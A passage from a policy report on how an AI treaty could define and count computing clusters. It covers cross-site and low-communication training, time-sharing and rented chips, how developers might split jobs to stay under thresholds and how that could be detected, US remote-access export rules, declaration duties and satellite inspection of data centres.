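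Both versions still require all sites to stay in sync, so a failure at one site holds up the rest. Failures are routine at this scale. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta's engineers, reports one interruption for about every 47,000 GPU-hours of training on Prometheus, the company's large cluster in Ohio. At that rate, a job on 140,000 chips would stop about every 20 minutes.

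### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's newest method, published in April 2026, divides the chips into groups called learners, which train at their own pace without waiting for one another. Each learner has its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared version of the model.

At each step, the syncer collects one fragment from each learner that is ready. It needs a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and waits a little longer for others if the schedule allows. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last update, combines the fragments, applies the second optimiser and sends the result back. A learner that has broken down misses the update and catches up later, after copying the latest state from a working learner if necessary.

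In the experiments, Douillard and colleagues usually used eight learners and 24 fragments. The learners exchanged each fragment every 24 steps and merged it two steps late. The researchers first simulated how fast the links between sites would have to be for a model with 5 billion parameters. The table shows the speeds, in gigabits a second, at which chips that take one second per step would spend 95 per cent of their time computing.

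| Method | Two sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, exchange at every step | 113 | 198 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit numbers | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit numbers | 0.49 | 0.84 |

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 198 with 0.84, a reduction of more than 200 times. Compressing the exchanged data to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of four, and the method itself for a factor of about 60. The compression seems to do little harm. In a test with a smaller model, it raised the error on unseen data by only 0.09 per cent, though compressing to 2-bit numbers ruined the model.

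The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters over real long-distance links, using eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the links between the regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training went about as fast as with all eight learners in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this last comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large run would have arranged faster links beforehand. Their caveat doesn't affect the finding that distance barely slowed training.

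The models were about as good as those from ordinary training, with some exceptions. Average scores on text tests were within a point of ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Scores on image tests were lower at all three sizes, by 0.8, 2.1 and 0.9 points, but this gap disappeared with longer training. After training on a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read), the 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text and 58.8 on images, against 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Sixteen learners did slightly worse than eight, so an operator can't keep adding sites without some loss of quality.

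The largest model in the experiments was about one-eightieth the size of a trillion-parameter model, and the team used thousands of chips rather than hundreds of thousands. The team expects the method to do better as models grow, and the trend in their results supports that. Drafters of a treaty meant to last decades would be unwise to assume that the method stops working at the scale relevant to the treaty.

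In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip fails every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster still did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that can continue on the remaining chips after a failure. But the assumed failure rate is about five times the interruption rate that Meta reports. For a rate closer to Meta's, the results for 150,000 to 300,000 simulated chips are a better guide. Those clusters did useful work 96 to 98 per cent of the time with eight learners and 80 to 88 per cent with ordinary training. Reliability alone is therefore a modest reason to adopt the method on present hardware.

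In another experiment, the team started with four learners, added up to twelve more whenever spare chips became available elsewhere, and then released them. This cut training time by 38 per cent for the same total computing, and the model was about as good. The team also mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips in one run without losing quality. The number of chips can therefore quadruple and shrink again during such a job, and the chips can be of different types. A treaty that defines a cluster by job has to require that chips be counted throughout the run and converted to H100-equivalents.

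### Who trains across sites now

Developers have trained models across several sites since at least Google's first Gemini model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained it in several data centres, although the number and the distances are not public. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* says Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) adds Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for which the distances are also unknown. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google divided the work for Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested the same approach on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

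Without these distances, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a treaty's campus rule would have treated any of these Gemini or GPT runs as one cluster.

Microsoft has been more open about where its sites are. Its Atlanta site, the second in the Fairwater family, began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the sites as directly connected to each other. They are about 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*, which is farther than North is from South. A dedicated optical network joins them. Tomorrow's World Today quotes Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, calling it "a network of sites supporting that one job". This describes what Microsoft built the network to do, but doesn't establish how many chips have worked on one model at the same time. Microsoft also uses the network to move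 different kinds of AI work between sites, so the same fibre can carry a joint training run one week and unrelated traffic the next.

Meta's Prometheus cluster is in one area, New Albany in Ohio, but is spread over many buildings, including conventional data centres, halls designed for AI and quickly erected temporary structures. Lee and colleagues report that its hundreds of thousands of GPUs are joined by miles of fibre and work as a single machine, and that Meta used the first phase to train its Muse models. At full size it should have about a million GPUs. Meta plans for all of them to work "in lockstep", so this is still tightly coupled training. During the main training of Muse Wonder, the cluster spent more than 85 per cent of its time on useful work despite interruptions.

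In October 2026 an American company, WhiteFiber, began renting out two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that the service uses 12 strands of leased fibre. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), by WEKA, which supplies the storage, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits a second and its round-trip time as 0.9 milliseconds. A link that fast could carry the trillion-parameter gradient in about an eighth of a second, so chips at the two sites could exchange data at every step with hardly any wait.

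China has a geographical reason to train across regions. Since 2022 its government has steered new data centres towards eight national hubs, several of them in inland provinces that have cheap power but are far from the coastal cities. A developer that wanted to combine the chips of two hubs would need the methods described here. The policy is not in itself evidence that anyone has trained a leading model that way.

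Power explains most of this activity. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centres*, Shilov (2026) says electricity and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond one data centre, and names Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on the networks. The example treaty's limit is also 100,000, so developers have an ordinary commercial reason to spread a cluster over several sites at about the size where such a limit would begin to apply.

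### A design with 23 sites

Epoch AI estimated how far the ordinary method, in which sites exchange data at every step, could go. Its researchers picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of unused capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each one, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GPUs.

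The researchers then imagined training a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, for a total of 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days. They estimated that the model could usefully process 1.1 billion tokens per step. The rest follows by arithmetic:

- 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per step ≈ 1.8 million steps
- 100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step
- 5 per cent of a step ≈ 0.25 seconds for each exchange

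Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Sending the gradient of 72 trillion 16-bit numbers between neighbouring sites takes another 0.19 seconds at 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) a second. The total, about 0.22 seconds, is within the target. Even if the chips were idle during the exchanges, the run would take at most five days longer than it would at a single site.

A link of 6 petabits a second has 3,000 times the capacity of the example fleet's leased fibre. The study puts the cost of the whole network at $410 million (about $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for the switches), compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and another $150 billion for the racks of chips. At the study's prices, a new fibre route from North to South would cost roughly $54 million, a little over 1 per cent of the price of the 140,000 chips it would join. Distance adds so little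 to the cost that the drafters of a rule based on distance can't rely on expense to keep sites from working together.

The researchers mention several weaknesses in the design. They assume that engineers have already solved the coordination problems within each site. Each added link is another possible point of failure. A developer would need permits from many local authorities, and the chosen power plants probably wouldn't offer all their spare capacity. The number of tokens per step is extrapolated from much smaller runs. But the researchers also chose the hardest case. Much of the computing at that scale would probably go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which require less communication between chips.

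The researchers expected companies to build the largest single sites they could and to spread training over a wide area only above about 10 gigawatts. Prometheus, a campus of about one gigawatt, fits the first prediction. But Microsoft linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta well before any company reached 10 gigawatts, so that threshold may have been too high.

### One coordinator or many volunteers

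The study calls its design "decentralized", a word that covers two different situations. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and no central body is in charge. By these definitions, the 23-site design is distributed, as are the Gemini runs, Fairwater and the March run.

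With distributed training, governments can still hold someone responsible under a treaty. One company decides what North and South compute, has the contracts for the fibre and electricity, and can stop the run if a government orders it to. In a fully decentralised project, people can join and leave without anyone's permission, participants' machines check one another's work automatically, and the run continues if some of the chips drop out. No project was fully decentralised by 2025, but several aimed to be.

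Decentralised projects have trained much weaker models so far. By 2025 two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models of around 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. The models did worse on tests than others of similar size, although Kryś and colleagues note that the projects mainly aimed to show that such training was possible. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such projects are growing about twentyfold a year but are unlikely to gather as much computing power as leading developers this decade. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is a serious handicap even with DiLoCo.

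How much volunteer projects matter depends on the treaty's limit. A project would need a huge number of members to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents. Volunteers have done something comparable once. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, though most were far slower than an H100 and the work needed little communication between them. Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a project with a few dozen well-equipped members could be a covered cluster, and no single member could report the project's size.

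*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents Mueller as the strongest sceptic. Mueller argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. Kryś and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. The new distributed training methods change how developers can arrange their chips, but training a model still takes as many operations as before. A developer that wants to perform 10^26 operations in three weeks still has to obtain about 140,000 H100-equivalents. The companies with the most chips can also adopt any improvement as quickly as the volunteers can.

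### The March run under each test

Splitting hardware into parts that each fall below a threshold weakens any limit on cluster size, and the three tests differ in how much.

| Training run | Campus rule | Fabric rule, 25 Gbit/s, long links count | Job rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| March run, North and South | 80,000 and 60,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| One model across Fairwater's two sites | two clusters | one cluster | one cluster |
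| One model on Prometheus | one cluster | one cluster | one cluster |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter experiment | at least four clusters | at least four clusters | one cluster |

The co-location test misses the March run because it counts North and South separately. It would also miss the run if the two sites were 83 kilometres apart, like WhiteFiber's two data centres. Prometheus is the exception because its buildings stand close together, but the result still depends on how the rule is worded. A campus rule would count all its chips as one cluster, while a rule based on single buildings would count each building as a separate cluster.

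The fabric test catches the March run only if the treaty counts long-distance links. President Biden's executive order would have left the run out because it required a cluster to be in a single data centre. MIRI's wording would include it, since the leased fibre carries 80 times the threshold of 25 gigabits a second. To count such links, a treaty could name the network layer that connects sites and give it a separate threshold. Fairwater's network has such a layer, along with separate ones for traffic within a rack and within a site, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

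But low-communication methods make any such threshold hard to justify. Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, far below MIRI's figure. Douillard says existing internet connections between data centres can provide that speed. A threshold low enough to treat those sites as one cluster would also join almost every data centre in the world. Larger models need faster links, so a threshold on the speed of the whole link still catches the biggest runs that exchange data at every step. It will catch fewer of the biggest runs as developers learn to exchange less data.

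The job test covers the March run because the 140,000 chips are training one model, and the definition doesn't consider the distance between them. Drafters who choose the exchange reading have to allow for longer gaps than the ten seconds between exchanges in March. If North and South exchanged data every 50 steps, the gap would be more than eight minutes. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet, went 38 minutes between exchanges. An upper limit of a minute would miss both cases, so the treaty would need a longer one, such as an hour, to cover them. If sites combine their copies only once, they are merging separately trained models, which the previous section covered.

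The definition also needs more careful wording to cover Decoupled DiLoCo. Its learners normally send data to the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, rather than to one another. Google's experiment would therefore count as eight separate clusters under a treaty that grouped only AI chips that exchange data directly, although all eight were training the same model. To avoid this, the definition has to treat chips as connected when data passes between them through other computers, even computers with no AI chips. It should also count a learner that is catching up after a failure, since its chips are still assigned to the job and will soon contribute again.

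## Time-sharing and rented chips

A job can gain and lose chips while it runs, even within one hall, because it shares the machines with other users' jobs. The owner may also rent the machines out, so that one company owns the chips and another decides what they compute. Neither company then has all the information an inspector needs.

### How a scheduler regroups chips

At nine in the morning, one of the six tenants in the example fleet's rental hall has 20,000 chips running three jobs, which use 12,000, 5,000 and 3,000 chips. An engineer then submits an urgent job that needs 16,000. The scheduler can interrupt the two larger jobs, which are less important, rather than leave the urgent one in the queue. It warns them, gives them a few minutes to save a checkpoint (a copy of everything they need to resume), stops them and starts the urgent job on their hosts.

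By a quarter past nine, the tenant's largest job has grown from 12,000 chips to 16,000. The scheduler fills the 1,000 spare chips with short tests. When the urgent job ends, the interrupted jobs resume from their checkpoints, perhaps on different hosts.

Jobs can also take turns on the same chips. Slurm, an open-source scheduler that many supercomputers use, can alternate between two jobs on the same hosts if both fit in memory, switching every 30 seconds by default. If two jobs alternate on 120,000 chips, each job uses all of them during its turn but gets only as much work done as it would on 60,000 chips of its own.

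The place and fabric tests measure capacity, so time-sharing and rental don't affect their totals. Under the job test, the total changes throughout the day, so drafters need a way to convert it into a single figure they can compare with the limit.

### Four ways to count over time

The unit for three of the four methods is the chip-hour, which is one chip assigned to a job for one hour.

- A peak count takes the largest number of chips on one job at any moment.
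- A sustained count takes the largest number that a job keeps throughout a stated period, such as a day.
- An average count adds up a job's chip-hours within a stated window and divides by the length of the window.
- A total count adds up a job's chip-hours from its start to its end.

The June job in the rental hall uses 110,000 chips for 168 hours, or about 18.5 million chip-hours, to perform its 2.6 × 10^25 operations. The March run on North and South uses 140,000 chips for 504 hours, or about 70.6 million chip-hours.

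| Way of counting | March run | June week | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 140,000 | 110,000 | both |
| Sustained for 24 hours | 140,000 | 110,000 | both |
| Sustained for 14 days | 140,000 | at most 20,000 | March |
| Average over 7 days | 140,000 | 110,000 | both |
| Average over 30 days | 98,000 | 26,000 | neither |
| Total, if the treaty allows 100,000 chips for 7 days (16.8 million chip-hours) | 70.6 million | 18.5 million | both |
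| Total, if the treaty allows 100,000 chips for 30 days (72 million chip-hours) | 70.6 million | 18.5 million | neither |

Monthly accounting would be convenient for companies, but it would make both runs legal. The June job would exceed a limit on average use only if the averaging window were shorter than 7.7 days. A 30-day average would also let a state put three million chips on one job for one day, as long as the job used none for the rest of the month. At 40 per cent utilisation, that day's work would be about 10^26 operations.

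The total number of chip-hours a job uses has little to do with the size of the cluster. A job on 10,000 chips for 11 weeks uses as many chip-hours as the June job. Multiplying the total by the chips' speed and utilisation gives the number of operations in the training run, which a treaty can limit separately.

### Tests, crashes and a rolling day

The peak count is the strictest, and it catches some harmless work. The owner of the rental hall might run a ten-minute test on all 120,000 chips after replacing the switches. Under a peak count, this would be a breach, although a training run of that length would perform less than a three-thousandth of the operations in the March run.

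A sustained count ignores the test, but it could also miss a long job that crashes often. At the interruption rate that Meta reports for its Prometheus cluster, a job on 110,000 chips would stop about every 26 minutes. If a treaty counted only jobs that ran for an hour without a break, the June job might never qualify, even if the tenant wasn't trying to avoid the limit. A tenant that was trying to could save a checkpoint and restart every 59 minutes. Drafters would have to count every restart from a checkpoint as a continuation of the same job.

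Averaging chip use over 24 hours avoids most of these problems. The ten-minute test counts as about 830 chips, and the two jobs that take turns on 120,000 chips count as 60,000 each. Short interruptions hardly change the result. The June job exceeds the limit after about 22 hours, while a job on a million chips would exceed it in less than two and a half hours.

The window has to be rolling, meaning any 24 hours in a row. If inspectors averaged over calendar days, a developer could run a job on 200,000 chips from noon on Monday to noon on Tuesday, and each day's average would be only 100,000.

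A daily average also gives a sensible result for relays. If North hands a model to South at noon, 140,000 different chips have worked on it that day, but never more than 80,000 at once. The average for the day is 70,000. Drafters should therefore add up chip-hours rather than count the different chips used during the window. The section on inspecting jobs discusses whether inspectors can trust the scheduler's records.

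### Partitions made of software

The owner of the rental hall keeps the tenants on its one physical fabric apart with software.

InfiniBand is a type of network common in AI clusters. The operator's management program gives each port a list of partition keys, which are numbers that identify the groups the port belongs to. Every packet carries a key, and the receiving port discards the packet if the key isn't on its list. With six keys, the owner can divide the hall among six tenants.

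On Ethernet, the other common type, operators often use virtual networks. One widespread method, VXLAN, wraps each packet in a second packet labelled with the number of the tenant's network. Equipment at the far end removes the outer packet and delivers the original only to hosts on that network. The label has 24 bits, enough for about 16 million separate networks on the same cables.

The owner can undo either kind of separation quickly. For the June job, it has to transfer 90,000 chips, in 11,250 hosts, from the other five tenants to the large one. Changing the keys or network numbers takes seconds or minutes, but the five tenants also have to save their work, and the owner has to erase their data and test the enlarged group, which could take hours or days.

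### Six clusters or one?

Whether the partitions should count depends on the test:

| Test | Ordinary week | June week |
|---|---|---|
| Co-location | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Fabric, counting every cable | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Fabric, counting only permitted routes | six of 20,000 | one of 110,000 and five of 2,000 |
| Job | at most 20,000 | 110,000 |

Partitions don't affect the co-location test, since the chips stay in the same building. If the treaty also requires common control, the answer depends on whether the owner or the tenants control the chips, a question covered in the section on place.

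The fabric test could treat the hall as one cluster or six, depending on which links it includes. Counting only permitted routes is fairer to the tenants, who can't exchange data over the fabric even if they want to. But the owner can change those routes faster than inspectors can arrive. If the treaty instead counts every link that the operator could activate within 30 days, a software partition would not divide the hall, which would be one cluster all year. For the hall to count as six, the owner would need a division that takes more than 30 days to reverse, such as the permanent physical separation discussed with the combined treaty text.

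Shared equipment also complicates counting by permitted routes. Tenants in one hall often use the same storage system, and an InfiniBand port can belong to several partitions at once. If all six tenants can reach one storage server, an inspector who follows the routes through it will count all 120,000 chips as one cluster. Drafters could end the route at the storage server, but two tenants could then use the low-communication methods described earlier to train one model, exchanging model updates through shared files.

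The job test depends on what the tenants are computing, so a partition is evidence of separate jobs but not proof. It shows that two groups of chips aren't exchanging data over the fabric, but the tenants may still be working together. One developer could rent all six blocks through six subsidiaries, connect them over the ordinary internet and run one training job across the whole hall.

### One developer, several landlords

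A developer can also spread a job across providers. Suppose it repeats the March run as one job on 140,000 chips, renting 35,000 from each of four cloud companies. Each provider sees a customer using about a third of the permitted cluster size and performing about 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

Renting from several companies isn't suspicious in itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed a $45 billion computing agreement with the British provider Nscale in August 2026, and DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reports negotiations over another of the same size. Anthropic has also agreed to lease $11.6 billion of capacity from Akamai, according to DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic*. That deal is for work on ordinary processors, which a limit on AI chips wouldn't count, so an inspector adding up contracts would first have to separate the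 two kinds of capacity.

Compute structuring means dividing work to stay below a regulatory threshold. The name comes from finance, where criminals split large payments into small ones that banks don't have to report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms. A developer can split a training run into stages and run each on a different account or provider, passing the partly trained model from one to the next. It can run the parts at the same time and exchange updates between them, as in the example with four providers. Or it can disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation or a service answering users.

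### Adding up the pieces

Seferis and Fist propose a detection method that relies mainly on information cloud providers already have. A provider knows how many hosts a customer booked and for how long, and it measures network traffic and power use to keep its equipment working. The provider doesn't need to read the customer's code or data.

The method has two stages. First, the provider compares each workload with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between hosts. It classifies workloads that exceed all three as training, and those that exceed only one or two as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the authors suggest setting the first threshold at 10^24, so that the method can detect a run divided into up to a hundred pieces.

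The second stage examines all of a customer's suspected training over every possible interval. It adds up workloads that follow one another, as well as simultaneous workloads that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined operations or the combined speed exceeds a limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

The speed limit matters most for a treaty on clusters, since limiting a cluster's size also limits its speed. The authors would set theirs low enough that a frontier training run would take at least three or four years, by which time they expect the model to be outdated. A developer would need only about 2,700 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in three years at 40 per cent utilisation. Each of the four 35,000-chip rentals would therefore trigger an inspection on its own.

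The same would be true of every tenant of the rental hall in an ordinary week, because each has 20,000 chips. The authors accept many false alarms on the grounds that few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable for deciding whom to question, but a treaty limit that low would prohibit most large tenants. If drafters raised it to match 100,000 chips, the method could detect a breach only if it first identified the four rentals as one job.

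It would do so by measuring the data that passes between them. The authors suggest setting the threshold by multiplying the size of the model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to allow for methods that communicate less. The size of that reduction matters. A developer that exchanges updates every 500 steps, in 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, cuts the traffic by a factor of 2,000. A threshold 1,000 times below normal traffic would miss that run, but one 10,000 times below would catch it.

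The authors thought low-communication training was unlikely to defeat their method, partly because the experiments they cite used four servers with eight H100s each and models of at most a billion parameters. Google DeepMind has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, which weakens that reason. Their other arguments hold up better. Even a thousandfold reduction in communication leaves a lot of data to transfer at frontier scale, and a training job normally has little reason to exchange data with the outside world. Regular bursts of traffic would also form a recognisable pattern.

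Disguising a training run is difficult because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. Bandwidth is a partial exception, since low-communication methods reduce it. But a workload counts as potential training if it exceeds any one of the three thresholds.

The method fails if the pieces exchange almost nothing. Seferis and Fist give the example of training several expert models independently and combining them at the end. They suggest that such training might require chips that can prove what they have computed.

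### Knowing the customer

These sums depend on the provider knowing who its customer is. The second stage of the method runs separately for each customer identifier, so if a developer rents from four providers through four front companies, nobody adds its workloads together. The authors assume that providers check identities and share their records of large workloads with one another or with a central body. They think providers could protect privacy by using coded identifiers instead of legal names. They also assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training.

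Banks work under similar "know your customer" rules. In January 2024, BIS proposed a version for the cloud that would require American providers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses and payment details and identify their ultimate owners. Ownership matters most for a cluster limit, because four companies with the same parent can have different names, addresses and bank accounts and so look like four unrelated customers.

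A bill in the US Congress takes a milder approach. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That could help with a customer who behaves strangely, but it wouldn't help much with the four rentals, because no single provider has seen anything worth reporting.

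A treaty body could close this gap with a register. Each provider would report how many chips each customer had and when, using an identifier tied to the customer's ultimate parent company. Inspectors would then know to question any customer whose total exceeded 100,000, though the total alone wouldn't prove a breach, since the customer might be running several unrelated jobs.

### American rules on remote access

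Until November 2026, US export controls applied to the chips but generally not to their remote use. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

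The government began asking about such customers in January 2026, in a BIS rule on chip exports to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) expects license applications involving remote users in third countries to face stricter disclosure requirements and closer scrutiny.

BIS was also drafting a broader system, which the administration withdrew in March. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which is based partly on leaked details, says the draft sorted purchases by size. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had a limited exemption. Larger buyers would have had to disclose who was leasing their capacity. If more than 200,000 chips were going to a single entity, the host government would have had to give security assurances.

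Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to obtain a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

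"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For an H100 that gives

990 × 16 = 15,840 with 16-bit numbers, and

1,980 × 8 = 15,840 with 8-bit numbers.

The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip hosts, and each tenant of the rental hall has about 26 times that number of chips. TPP also removes the ambiguity over number formats in the older American reporting rules. Drafters could define an H100-equivalent as 15,840 TPP, which would base it on a unit that export officials already use.

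Capacity counts towards the threshold if it is in one data centre or in several "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), these are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. North and South would probably qualify all year if their owner used the fibre to copy data and move customers between them. The definition is based on the network's purpose and sets no minimum speed. It would be hard to apply to an operator that used the fibre for only one of the three purposes.

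The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. It also expects arguments over how to add up the capacity. BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If twenty unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in one hall, the first wording suggests that no customer is over the threshold, and the second suggests that their combined 2,000 chips are well over it.

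A developer could still split a job across providers. For example, a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. It would then have 7,000 chips, though no data centre would exceed the threshold or be linked to another. The rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but not what those customers rent elsewhere. According to a press release from BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from using remote computing to get round restrictions on physical chips. A cluster limit has a different aim, and it would need to add up the chips a customer rents from all providers.

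### Who has to declare

A large data centre can involve several companies. *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Nvidia has partnered with SB Energy to secure land, power and building space at a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the tenant. The arrangement initially covers 4.25 gigawatts, which could power about three million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. If a treaty required "the owner" to declare the cluster, the companies could reasonably disagree about which of them it meant.

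It makes sense to ask each party for what it can see:

| Party | Knows directly | Has to ask others about |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Power supply, floor space, leases | Number and type of chips |
| Operator of the chips and network | Hosts, cables, partitions, which tenant has which hosts and when | What the tenants compute, and what they rent elsewhere |
| Tenant | Its own jobs and models, and its chips at every provider | Other tenants and the rest of the fabric |

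The co-location and fabric tests need a declaration from the operator, and the building's owner to confirm the power supply. The job test also needs a declaration from the tenant, because in the example with four providers only the developer knows that the 140,000 chips are training one model. If both parties declare, inspectors can compare their declarations. If a tenant reports one job on 35,000 chips but four operators together report renting it 140,000, the tenant would have to explain the difference.

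The American rule puts most of the duty on the supply side. Exporters initially need the licence, but if a data centre begins to provide significant computing power to a restricted company after the chips arrive, the duty falls on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a party that took no part in the original sale. A treaty needs the same provision, because the June job begins with a change in network settings, long after the last chip delivery. But "owner, operator or other party" is too loose for a declaration, because each could assume that another had filed it. The treaty could make the operator responsible by default and let the parties transfer the duty only in writing.

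Tenants also sublet, and if the large tenant in the rental hall passes 50,000 chips on to another company, the operator may not know. The American rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so the duty to find out who is using the chips still applies when there is an intermediary. A treaty could require every tenant that sublets to declare its customers, just as an operator would.

### Which state answers for a foreign tenant

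Suppose the rental hall is in one country and the tenant with the June job has its headquarters in another. The first country could be responsible because the chips are on its territory, or the second because its company decides what they compute.

Territory is the simpler basis because the host state can send inspectors, cut the power and prosecute the operator. But territory works badly as a basis when a job is spread over several countries. If the four providers are in four countries, each host state finds only a customer using 35,000 chips, which is not a breach.

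Under the American rule, a company's status depends instead on its headquarters and ultimate parent, so moving a job to a data centre abroad doesn't change it. The developer's home state would then be responsible for all 140,000 chips and could order the company to report them, but it would have trouble checking the report because the machines are in other countries. Fudan University argued that the withdrawn American draft would have let US officials inspect foreign data centres and read their operating logs, challenging the host country's judicial sovereignty. An international inspectorate would reduce that problem among the treaty's members, since each host would have agreed to the inspections in advance.

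The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit banned activities on its territory and to extend its criminal law to its own citizens wherever they are. The second duty covers individuals but doesn't mention companies, so an AI treaty would have to add them, perhaps using the American test of a company's ultimate parent.

Making two states responsible for the same chips doesn't double the size of a cluster. The June job still uses 110,000 chips, and both states have a duty to stop it. Double counting would matter only if the treaty also gave each country a total allowance of chips. Drafters would then have to assign rented chips to one state, and the host is the easier choice because its inspectors can count them.

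If some countries stay outside the treaty, it also needs to assign responsibility both by where the chips are and by the company's home country. If a company from a non-member state rents 110,000 chips in a member's territory, the host state is responsible. If a member's company rents them in a non-member state, treaty inspectors can't enter the data center, and only the company's home government can make it declare the job.

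## Inspecting buildings and cables

Owners, operators and tenants can make mistakes or lie in their declarations, so inspectors need their own evidence. For the co-location test, they can start collecting it by satellite, without entering the country. Governments are used to this. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellite monitoring alone.

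### Cooling towers, generators and substations

An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse from above, apart from the equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the group finds and measures data centres, lists three signs: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. An analyst can usually pick these out in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

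The cooling units also allow a rough count of the chips, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the units, measures their fans and estimates from manufacturers' specifications how much heat they can remove. Then

**IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, with its share of the server and network**

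IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts misidentified the type of cooling equipment and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For North's 80,000 chips, that range is about 57,000 to 112,000, even if the analyst knows the type of chip.

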